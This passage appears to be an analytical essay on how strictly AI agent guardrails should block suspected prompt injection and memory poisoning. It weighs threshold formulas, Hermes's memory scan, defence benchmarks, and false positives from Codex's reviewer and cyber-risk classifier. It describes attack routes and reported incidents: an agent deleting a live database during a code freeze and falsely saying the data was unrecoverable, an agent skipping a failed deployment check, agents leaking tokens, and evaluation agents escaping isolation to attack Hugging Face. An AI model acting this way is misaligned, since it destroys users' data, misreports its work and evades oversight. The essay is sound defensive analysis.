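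A later check on actions makes it safer to let suspicious text through. Suppose a successful injection does 1,000 units of harm, the agent follows 20% of the injections it reads, and a warning cuts this to 10%. Suppose also that a later check on tool calls misses 17% of the harmful actions, auto mode's miss rate for overreach. An attack that reaches the agent then does 200 units of harm on average without a warning, 100 with one, and 17 with both a warning and the later check. If a mistaken warning does no harm, the threshold formula gives these results.

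| If the agent receives the text | Withhold a search result (wrongful block costs 1) above | Withhold the user's contract (wrongful block costs 20) above |
|---|---|---|
| Without a warning or later check | 0.5% | 9% |
| With a warning | 1% | 17% |
| With a warning and a later check | 5.6% | 54% |

The percentages are the chance that the flagged text is an attack. With both protections in place, a scanner should withhold the contract only if its flag is more likely right than wrong. Few scanners will meet that standard where attacks are rare. If 1 document in 1,000 contained an attack, even a scanner that caught 90% of injections and flagged only 1% of harmless documents would be right in about 8% of its flags, which is enough to withhold a search result but not the contract.

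The calculation assumes that the later check is no more likely to fail on attacks that fool the agent than on other attacks. This is more plausible for auto mode, because its action classifier never reads fetched content, so a malicious file can't influence it directly. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another late check, for agents that propose changes to code. This check inspects the agent's proposed output with a language model or with only the developer's own fixed scans.

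A check on actions can't help when the harm is in the agent's answer. If text on a web page leads an AI travel agent to recommend a bad hotel, there may be no suspicious tool call to block. A check on replies, like Uber's, could stop the agent from giving medical advice, but it might miss the bad hotel because recommending hotels is part of the agent's job. For agents that mainly give advice, a scanner should therefore withhold suspect pages more readily, especially when the agent can get the same information elsewhere.

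## Which way should checks on memory lean?

A check on memory should be stricter than a check on a single prompt only if somebody will notice what it refuses. Otherwise a wrongful block can last as long as a bad entry that the check lets through, and it is usually better to hold or label a suspicious entry than to refuse it.

An agent's memory consists of notes or records that it saves in one session and loads in later ones. Hermes keeps two short files, one for notes about the user's projects and computers and one for facts about the user. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes copies both into the system prompt at the start of every session. It adds entries without being asked, for example when it learns which operating system a server runs or that the user dislikes long answers. Other systems store far more and retrieve only the entries that seem relevant to the current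 question.

### Both errors last

An attacker who deceives an agent without memory can affect only one request. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that once a false statement is in memory, the agent can retrieve it in every later session that it matches. *PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for securing agents' memory, cites an attack in which one untrusted tool result plants an entry that does nothing until a later session. Filtering that session's prompt would be too late, because the entry is already in memory.

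A wrongful block also has lasting effects. If a check blocks an agent from saving a note that a server uses an unusual port, the agent will try the wrong port next week and again the week after. The user sees a forgetful agent and has no reason to suspect a guardrail.

The threshold formula therefore needs a duration for each error. Let a harmful entry cost M per session on average and stay for n sessions, and let a missing fact cost B per session and stay missing for k sessions. The check should block an entry when its chance of being harmful exceeds

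kB/(kB + nM).

The table uses invented costs of 100 minutes per session for a harmful entry and one minute per session for a missing fact.

| Situation | Harmful entry stays for | Fact is missing for | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 1 session | 1 session | 1% |
| Memory, and the user learns of the block at once | 50 sessions | 1 session | 0.02% |
| Memory, and nobody learns of the block | 50 sessions | 50 sessions | 1% |
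| The same, but someone finds harmful entries early | 5 sessions | 50 sessions | 9% |

Persistence multiplies the losses from both wrongful blocks and misses, so it doesn't justify a stricter check by itself. In the second row, it does justify one, because the user can correct a wrongful block straight away while a miss goes on doing harm. In the last row, the check should be more lenient than one on a single prompt.

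The formula assumes that a harmful entry can do the same damage in every session. Some damage, such as the theft of a password, happens only once. If an entry has a 2% chance of causing the theft in each session, the chance of theft within 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The expected loss is then about 32 times that of a single session, not 50 times. If the chance is 50% per session, 50 sessions only double the expected loss. The number of sessions therefore matters most for entries that are unlikely to do harm in any one session.

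### What Hermes refuses to save

Hermes scans every memory entry before saving it, using the same patterns as for project files plus others, such as one for files that control remote access. According to comments in its source code, *Memory Tool Module*, Hermes uses the broadest set of patterns here because a harmful entry persists until someone removes it, and because the user can rewrite an entry that the scan flags.

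When an entry matches, Hermes doesn't save it or any other changes the agent submitted with it. It returns an error only to the agent, which may tell the user, reword the note or carry on without it. The second reason for the broad patterns therefore holds only if the agent tells the user about the error, which is far from certain because the agent also saves notes during a background review after it has replied. Nous Research's troubleshooting guide for forgotten facts doesn't include the scan among its five things to check.

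The scan would even block one of Nous Research's own examples of a good entry, which records a test server's port and the location of the key for logging in to it. One of the 12 patterns in an earlier version of *Memory Tool Module* matches the usual path of the folder where such keys are stored, and the July 2026 version kept that pattern. The entry doesn't contain the key itself, but the agent would lose both the key's location and the port number.

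Both versions also reject any entry containing certain invisible joining characters, such as those in Persian words and some emoji. Nous Research exempts emoji joiners from its similar check on commands, but not from the memory scan. An agent that takes notes in Persian could therefore lose many harmless notes.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-10223* (2026) records that the memory scan was incomplete in versions up to 2026.4.30 and could let injected instructions through.

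The July version also scans the files again at the start of each session. If an entry matches, Hermes logs a warning and gives the model a placeholder instead, but keeps the original on disk. A miss does less harm under this design, because an improved list of patterns can catch an entry that an older list accepted. Keeping the original also lets a user recover an entry that was wrongly blocked. But the placeholder includes instructions for deleting the original, and if the agent followed them, the loss would be permanent.

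Another agent, Rubino, also refuses suspicious entries outright. Its developers accepted more false positives because the agent can rephrase a blocked note, whereas a planted instruction "has no antidote". One of their patterns would block the harmless note "Ignore the previous style guide and use the 2026 one", but this does little harm if the agent tries again in other words. Saying that a planted instruction has no antidote is too strong, because a user can delete it, though deletion can't undo what the agent has already done.

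A narrower scan avoids much of this problem. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* (2026) describes a scan that looks for 14 patterns typical of passwords and access keys and tells the agent which patterns it found. The agent rarely needs the secret itself in its notes, because it can record where the secret is stored.

### Holding, labelling and undoing

Refusal is only one possible response to a suspicious entry. The others mostly make one of the two errors less costly.

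| Response | Error that becomes cheaper | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to save the entry | Neither, though misses become rarer | The agent lacks the fact, perhaps without the user knowing |
| Quarantine it for review | Wrongful block | The fact is missing until someone reviews it |
| Label it with its source | Wrongful block, and also a miss if the program enforces the label | The label can get lost |
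| Ask the user | Wrongful block | Questions take time, and users may approve without reading |
| Scan again when loading | Miss | A new pattern can hide useful old notes |
| Roll back later | Miss | Earlier actions stand, and good facts may go too |

Hermes offers both asking and a form of quarantine, through an approval setting that is off by default. With the setting on, Hermes asks the user about new notes made in an interactive terminal session and queues all others for review. A saved note has no effect until the next session, so a user who reviews the queue before then loses nothing by the delay. The scan still applies after approval, so Hermes can refuse a note that the user has accepted. The approval step fails open. If its code can't load, Hermes doesn't ask and saves any note that passes the scan.

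People may be better at reviewing notes than commands. Hermes can show a whole entry in the prompt, and users can check notes about themselves, such as a preference for metric units. They are less likely to spot a false technical detail that the agent picked up from a web page. Asking them to review every note would also tire them, so it makes sense to ask mainly about notes from outside sources.

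A source label lets an agent keep using a fact without fully trusting it. For example, an agent might save a supplier's new bank details from an email. With an enforced label, it could mention the details in an answer but would have to ask the user before sending money to that account. The user answers one extra question if the email is genuine, and can stop the payment if it is fraudulent.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compared labels that a model could only read with labels that the surrounding program enforced, on the same tasks with the same six models. Readable labels were nearly enough for four company-hosted models, but clearly not enough for a fifth hosted model and one with downloadable weights. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that readable labels didn't reliably stop harmful actions. Enforcement is therefore the safer default, particularly in a product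 that lets users change the model.

Enforcement depends on the label being right. When an agent condenses several notes into one, the summary can lose the record of its source and appear to come from the user. In the *Memory Provenance Laundering* tests, a gate without reliable labels blocked attacks but also harmless actions the user had confirmed. *Ask, Forget, Repair* found a related problem when an agent merged trusted and untrusted entries. The merged entry counted as untrusted, so a model that followed the label asked users for details they had already given. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to validate summaries, tool results and messages from other agents as carefully as new user input.

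Rollback shortens the life of a harmful entry, which lowers n in the formula. In Hermes, deleting an entry from the file doesn't remove it from a session that has already loaded it. A chat on a messaging service can continue as one session for weeks, so the user should start a new session after deleting the entry.

Finding everything to delete can be harder. *Ask, Forget, Repair* reports that removing all the notes from a malicious source works only if the agent preserved the source when writing them, so a designer who wants rollback has to record sources from the start. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, says that no benchmark yet measures the storage and delay this adds. Deleting notes after a fixed time needs no labels, but it removes legitimate facts along with planted ones.

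AWS recommends checking the signature on each entry whenever an agent reads its memory. This reveals whether someone has altered an entry since the agent saved it, but it doesn't catch a harmful entry that the agent saved in the normal way, because that entry will have a valid signature.

### Measuring what the agent forgets

Many tests of memory defences measure only how well they stop attacks. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) judges instructions such as "do not form memories from external content" by how often harmful entries still get saved, so an assistant that saved nothing would get a perfect score. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) recounts that moderation filters and sanitization failed against an earlier attack because the planted entries looked plausible. That result does not measure how often those defences would refuse ordinary notes.

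*MemPoison* (2026) measured accuracy on ordinary tasks and the success of attacks for ten agents. Without a defence, the agents answered 91–97% of ordinary tasks correctly, and planted memories moved 55–67% of answers towards the attacker's target. The table gives the results for two defences.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks correct | Answers corrupted by planted memories |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unusual entries | 94.0% | 43.4% |
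| Sanitization of entries | 93.0% | 27.3% |

Sanitization prevented far more corruption but did slightly worse on ordinary tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 involves a planted memory, sanitization is the better choice when a corrupted answer is more than about 64 times as bad as a failed ordinary task. This ratio is rough because it depends on a difference of about one percentage point in ordinary accuracy. Sanitization's effectiveness also varied widely by attack, with corruption ranging from 8% to 37% across the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

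Task accuracy can hide wrongful blocks, because a missing note lowers it only if a task needs that note. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) looked for wrongful blocks directly by running four defences with no attack present and everything else unchanged. Sanitization and a check on sources never intervened. A language model used to detect anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 conversation turns (0.4%). The fourth defence, which used a model to judge memories as the agent retrieved them, dropped 2.2% of those it judged.

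Although that last figure looks small, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory, as would be expected if drops were independent and each question drew on about seven memories. In a blind audit of 50 drops, the memory's content justified only two. Accuracy still changed by only +0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). The missing memories apparently mattered little to the benchmark's questions, but a small loss remains possible, and a user's own notes may have fewer substitutes.

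A check that never intervenes on ordinary memories may not intervene on harmful ones either. *Utility Under Attack* planted 360 false statements in an established memory benchmark, and a content screen refused none of them. A false statement can look just like a true one because it need not contain an instruction or a suspicious phrase.

The same study tested ranking memories by how much the system trusts their source. This can make an untrusted entry impossible to retrieve when a moderately similar trusted one exists. Suppose the user told the agent that a meeting is on Tuesday, and a colleague's email later moves it to Thursday. The agent might then never retrieve the new date. The entry would still be in memory, so a count of refused writes would not include this wrongful block.

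Detectors built for prompt injection also miss many attacks on memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four detectors. The one that did best on attacks with obvious signs caught 84% of them, but only 43% of attacks with weak signs. Retraining the detectors or adapting them to memory attacks didn't meaningfully help.

The choice of harmless test cases can also hide wrongful blocks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-positive rate was first measured on sessions that contained an attack but no data theft. A follow-up with 13 models used ordinary sessions, in which the agents had saved only facts such as deadlines and contact details. The detector flagged every session in which an agent recalled something and then sent a message, so its false-positive rate depended on how often each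 model did this. An agent that checks a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that sends stolen data to a stranger. The recipient's address distinguishes the two, but the detector's designers deliberately excluded it.

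## What do issue trackers and incident reports show?

Public records show which mistakes guardrails make and how developers respond, but not how often the mistakes happen. When a security researcher finds that a check can miss something harmful, the result is often an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in vulnerability databases. A wrongful block, if anyone reports it, becomes only an ordinary issue in the project's own tracker.

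picoclaw, an open-source agent, has had both errors in a single function that checks shell commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-36045* (2026) records that the function's blocklist of eight regular expressions was incomplete. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-36045* repeats the description, although Red Hat found that the flaw affects none of its supported products. The same function could also stop harmless work. The contributor maxmilian, in *fix(tools): stop workspace guard misreading scheme-less URLs*, explains that it mistook part of a weather site's address for a file path outside the project folder. The record of that mistake is a proposed fix in picoclaw's tracker.

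Comparing the number of advisories with the number of complaints about wrongful blocks compares possible errors with actual ones. Researchers can find a gap by reading or testing a rule, without anyone being harmed, so an advisory usually means that a check could let something harmful through, whereas a complaint usually means that a check did stop someone's work.

Even when reported errors are real, their counts depend on how often people report each kind. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 1,000 actions and misses 10 that it should have blocked. If people report 1 in 500 of the wrongful blocks and half of the misses, the public record will contain two wrongful blocks and five misses, although wrongful blocks were 100 times as common.

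Some users don't know that a guardrail has affected them. In February 2026 a Codex user wrote in an *Ask HN* post on Hacker News that the agent had become slower and felt different during the afternoon. The user had to turn on detailed logs to discover that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The likely cause was OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier, which sends suspicious requests to that model. At the time OpenAI was still planning to add notices to Codex, according to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's community forum. Without notices, users who didn't read the logs had nothing specific to report.

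Vendors have counts that outsiders lack. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors how often Codex's automatic reviewer denies a request, how often users override it and which commands it reviews most. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether ten complaints represent ten wrongful blocks or ten thousand.

### The Codex rollback

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released Codex version 0.144.0 with new instructions for this reviewer, the separate model that judges Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. The instructions were meant to catch more dangerous actions. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, the fullest account, reports that the reviewer then treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as attempts to steal data, and blocked people from publishing software packages and running scripts that replace old passwords. On 13 July OpenAI restored the previous instructions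 in version 0.144.2.

The evidence for the rollback is good. Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note, which explains the return to the earlier policy as "rolling back a prompting regression". Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) separately confirms the date of the original release.

The evidence for the blocked pushes is weaker. It is unclear from the quoted note whether the regression caused misses or wrongful blocks. For the pushes, Vaughan cites the release notes of 0.144.0, which are unlikely to include complaints about that same release. The claims about packages and passwords have no citation. The six issues that Vaughan summarises all concern the cyber-risk classifier, which is a different check.

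Still, the account is plausible, because OpenAI designed the reviewer to block sending private data to untrusted destinations, and a push sends private code to another computer. Whether that is a leak depends on who controls the repository, which the command alone may not show. A small change in how the instructions define a trusted destination could therefore affect pushing code, one of the most common steps in programming.

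A developer whose push failed on 10 July would have had little reason to suspect the update. Neither Tech Dev Notes' summary of the release nor the headline features in Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) mention the reviewer. The repair reached only people who installed the new version, so someone who keeps a session open all week, a habit that *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) warns about, can still be using the old one.

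A simple test could catch a failure this large, even though, as Vaughan argues, no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions for a language model will be an improvement. OpenAI already had a sample of past requests that users had approved. Suppose such a sample contains 1,000 requests, including 20 pushes, and the old reviewer denies nine requests, none of them pushes. If the new reviewer denies the same nine requests and every push, denials rise from 9 to 29. It is unclear from the release note whether OpenAI ran a test like this before the update.

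If the new instructions did catch more dangerous actions, rolling them back lost that benefit. OpenAI hasn't published miss rates for the two versions, so we can't tell how large the loss was.

Later releases both tightened and loosened the guardrails. Version 0.144.5, out by 16 July, included a fix to the detection of dangerous commands. In August, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, OpenAI tightened the defaults for models trained in cybersecurity. When a user selects one, Codex now restricts where the model can write files and uses the automatic reviewer if it is available. In September, *Codex CLI v0.153.0 Stable* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped running the reviewer in Full Access workflows. This prevents the reviewer from wrongly blocking actions there, but also removes a check from the sessions with the fewest other limits.

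### Complaints about the cyber-risk classifier

The cyber-risk classifier looks for signs that the user is hacking someone else's systems. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to the weaker model. In some cases Codex hides the answer altogether.

Vaughan lists complaints from people doing several kinds of work. Four of them show the range.

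| Issue | What the user was doing | What the user complained about |
|---|---|---|
| 19738 | Routine system administration | Cyber-risk flags |
| 28015 | Maintaining a local code repository | Repeated interruptions |
| 32225 | Defending systems against attacks | The Codex app became "operationally unusable" |
| 32468 | Authorised defensive work on a local repository | Codex repeatedly hid its answers |

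Other users reported being flagged while reorganising user-interface code and while speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. Vaughan concludes that the classifier mostly affects security and infrastructure staff. He may be right, because their work involves words such as "token" and "exploit", but a list of complaints isn't enough to establish it. The issues also don't establish that every flag was wrong, because an attacker could describe a job as authorised too, and neither the classifier nor a reader of the tracker can verify the description.

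Vaughan counts at least ten substantial complaints between April and July but summarises only six. One of the six, issue 12171, is probably from February, since Vaughan's earlier article dates issue 12125 to that month.

OpenAI's replies in the tracker were brief. On an April issue, staff thanked the user and wrote, "This will help us tune our classifier." An engineer answered issue 20234 similarly. But complaints are one-sided evidence, because an attacker whom the classifier misses has no reason to file an issue. A classifier tuned only on complaints would become steadily more lenient, so OpenAI also needs examples of attacks that got through.

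In August OpenAI acknowledged the problem more openly, writing in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Its remedy, the Daybreak programme, reduces such blocks for people and organisations that the company has approved.

By late 2026, an individual applying for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access, which is for defensive work, needed a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, and OpenAI could still refuse the application. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. To get fewer refusals on those models, a user needs Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks such as penetration tests and is open only to organisations.

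Approval doesn't end the wrongful blocks either. OpenAI warns that approved users may still see safety messages, and that its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. It also removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

Verifying users is a sensible way to reduce wrongful blocks. If verified users are a tenth as likely to be attackers, the odds that a flag on one of them is correct are also about a tenth as high, so the check can be more lenient with them. But the programme doesn't help the developer who was flagged while reorganising a user interface, because that person has no security role and may never think to apply.

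Blue also seems to be of little use to security professionals whose authorised work includes attacking systems. In an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work.

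OpenAI applies separate safeguards to businesses that build products on its models, and a wrongful flag on one user can also affect that user's colleagues. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation's access to the most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. An organisation can reduce this risk by labelling each request with an identifier for the user who made it, so that OpenAI can suspend one user instead.

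### How open-source maintainers responded

Developers of open-source agents have responded to reported misses by widening rules, redesigning checks or explaining that a check was never meant to keep attackers out.

After a security audit, GoCeylan (2026) proposed a wider blocklist for picoclaw and added 13 tests for the newly blocked commands. Such tests confirm that a rule stops what it should. To find wrongful blocks, a project also needs tests with harmless commands, such as the request to the weather site. maxmilian's proposed fix would narrow the rule that stopped that request. This is a different rule from the one GoCeylan wanted to widen, so picoclaw isn't an example of developers widening a rule and then regretting it.

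The clearest such example is the Codex reviewer, a classifier. The closest example among fixed rules is Hermes's protection of SSH settings, which Nous Research relaxed from a refusal to a request for approval. Neither case shows how often stricter checks have to be loosened, because developers may add exceptions without explaining them publicly.

A series of reports can also exaggerate the number of separate faults. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19243* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw in the command check of nanobot, another open-source agent. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.3.0 and pointed out that five reports they had received were variants of the same problem. The project's developers have also considered making wrongful blocks less disruptive by letting the agent try another approach after a blocked command instead of treating the block as fatal.

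OSV's advisory on OpenClaw's allowlist says its coverage was incomplete, but rates the flaw as medium because it was "not an authentication boundary break". OpenClaw's maintainers consider anyone who can log in a trusted operator, and they intend the allowlist to help that person avoid unintended commands. They still treated the gap as a security problem, because text from a stranger can influence what the agent runs. Calling the allowlist a safety aid is fair to operators who might otherwise rely on it too heavily, but it doesn't reduce how often the allowlist misses a command it should catch.

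A Claude Code user, John, had written a rule to block `git clean`, which deletes files git isn't tracking, but the rule failed to stop the agent from running the command. *the receipt was lying*, a blog post written in the agent's voice, describes what followed. John reported the gap, which someone else had reported two weeks earlier, and proposed a fix of 573 lines with 34 tests. He also installed his own stricter check, which then blocked the agent while it was writing the post. The post calls this "the correct behavior", but the check probably matched a command that the draft only quoted. If so, the block was a mistake, because quoting a command doesn't delete any files.

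| Case | Surface | Check | Error | Reported by | Direction of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewer | Tool calls | Learned classifier | Wrongful blocks | Vaughan; OpenAI confirmed a regression | Looser |
| Codex cyber-risk classifier | Prompts and replies | Learned classifier | Wrongful flags | Users | Looser for approved users |
| picoclaw blocklist | Tool calls | Fixed rule | Misses | Security auditors | Stricter |
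| picoclaw path check | Tool calls | Fixed rule | Wrongful blocks | A contributor | Looser, if accepted |
| nanobot command check | Tool calls | Fixed rule | Misses | Outside reporters | Stricter |
| OpenClaw allowlist | Tool calls | Fixed rule | Misses | A security advisory | Purpose clarified |
| Claude Code refusal rule | Tool calls | Fixed rule | Misses | Two users | Stricter, if accepted |
| Hermes memory scan | Memory | Fixed rule | Misses | A security advisory | Unknown |

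All the misses in the table involve fixed rules, and both classifier cases are wrongful blocks or flags. This doesn't mean that classifiers rarely miss anything, because anyone can read an open-source blocklist and look for gaps, whereas outsiders mostly notice a company's classifier when it interferes with their work. Classifier misses also tend to be reported elsewhere. For example, Trębacz and colleagues disclosed in a blog post that OpenAI's testers had misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands it shouldn't have.

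### Could a fixed rule have prevented the damage?

Incident reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they can't provide a miss rate either. A designer can use them to evaluate a possible rule by checking whether it would have prevented the damage and what ordinary work it would also have stopped.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's programming agent when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored.

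The freeze was only an instruction to the model. A fixed rule making the live database read-only would have enforced it without blocking any work Lemkin wanted, because he had already ruled out all changes. Outside a freeze, the same rule would block every update to the live data. A narrower rule could block only the deletion of whole tables, though developers sometimes delete them on purpose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead announced automatic separation of the development and live databases, which lets an agent delete test data without touching customers' records.

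A year later OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex. Most happened in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or the automatic reviewer. The model had tried to make the name of the user's home folder refer to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted the real one. A rule against deleting the home folder would block almost no legitimate work. It should check which folder the name refers to when the command runs, because a rule that matches only the name would also block the deletion of a temporary folder that had been given that name. It would also have to apply in Full Access mode, as Hermes's rules against catastrophic commands do in its most permissive mode.

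The three incidents that Anthropic mentions from its internal log are harder to prevent with such a narrow rule. The first was the deletion of shared branches. Teams routinely delete branches after merging them into the main project, so blocking every deletion would be a nuisance. A better rule would block deletion only when a branch contains unmerged work, which a program can check.

The second was the upload of an engineer's access token. A scan for text formatted like a token could have stopped it, but would also stop an engineer from deliberately giving a computing job the token it needs. Asking for confirmation would work better here, especially if the question named the token and its destination.

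The third was an attempt to change the structure of a live database. An operator could prevent this by giving the agent a read-only database account. Developers would then have to make planned changes themselves or through a separate release process, which many teams would accept for a database that customers depend on.

Anthropic also describes actions that auto mode blocked. In one case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A fixed rule could refuse that option. It would mainly stop urgent repairs when the check itself is broken, and a person could approve those by hand. In another case, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. A rule against reading those files would have stopped it, but would also stop agents from diagnosing failed logins, which is a common request.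 A classifier that takes the user's request into account has a real advantage here. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate correct blocks and didn't publish a similar selection of wrongful ones.

Leaks often involve a step that a rule can recognise. The agents that leaked company screenshots put them in public GitHub repositories. A company could forbid its agents to create public repositories, and most of its developers would rarely notice, though those who publish open-source software would need an exception. A company could also scan for credentials like the one Together AI's agent published. The scan would sometimes block documentation that contains a made-up example key, but replacing the key takes a minute.

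In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A properly enforced rule that let the agents contact only the computers in the test would have prevented the attack and stopped little legitimate work, because staff could have installed the necessary software beforehand. But the agents were already supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI now advises customers who use its models for security work to test the boundaries of their sandboxes regularly.
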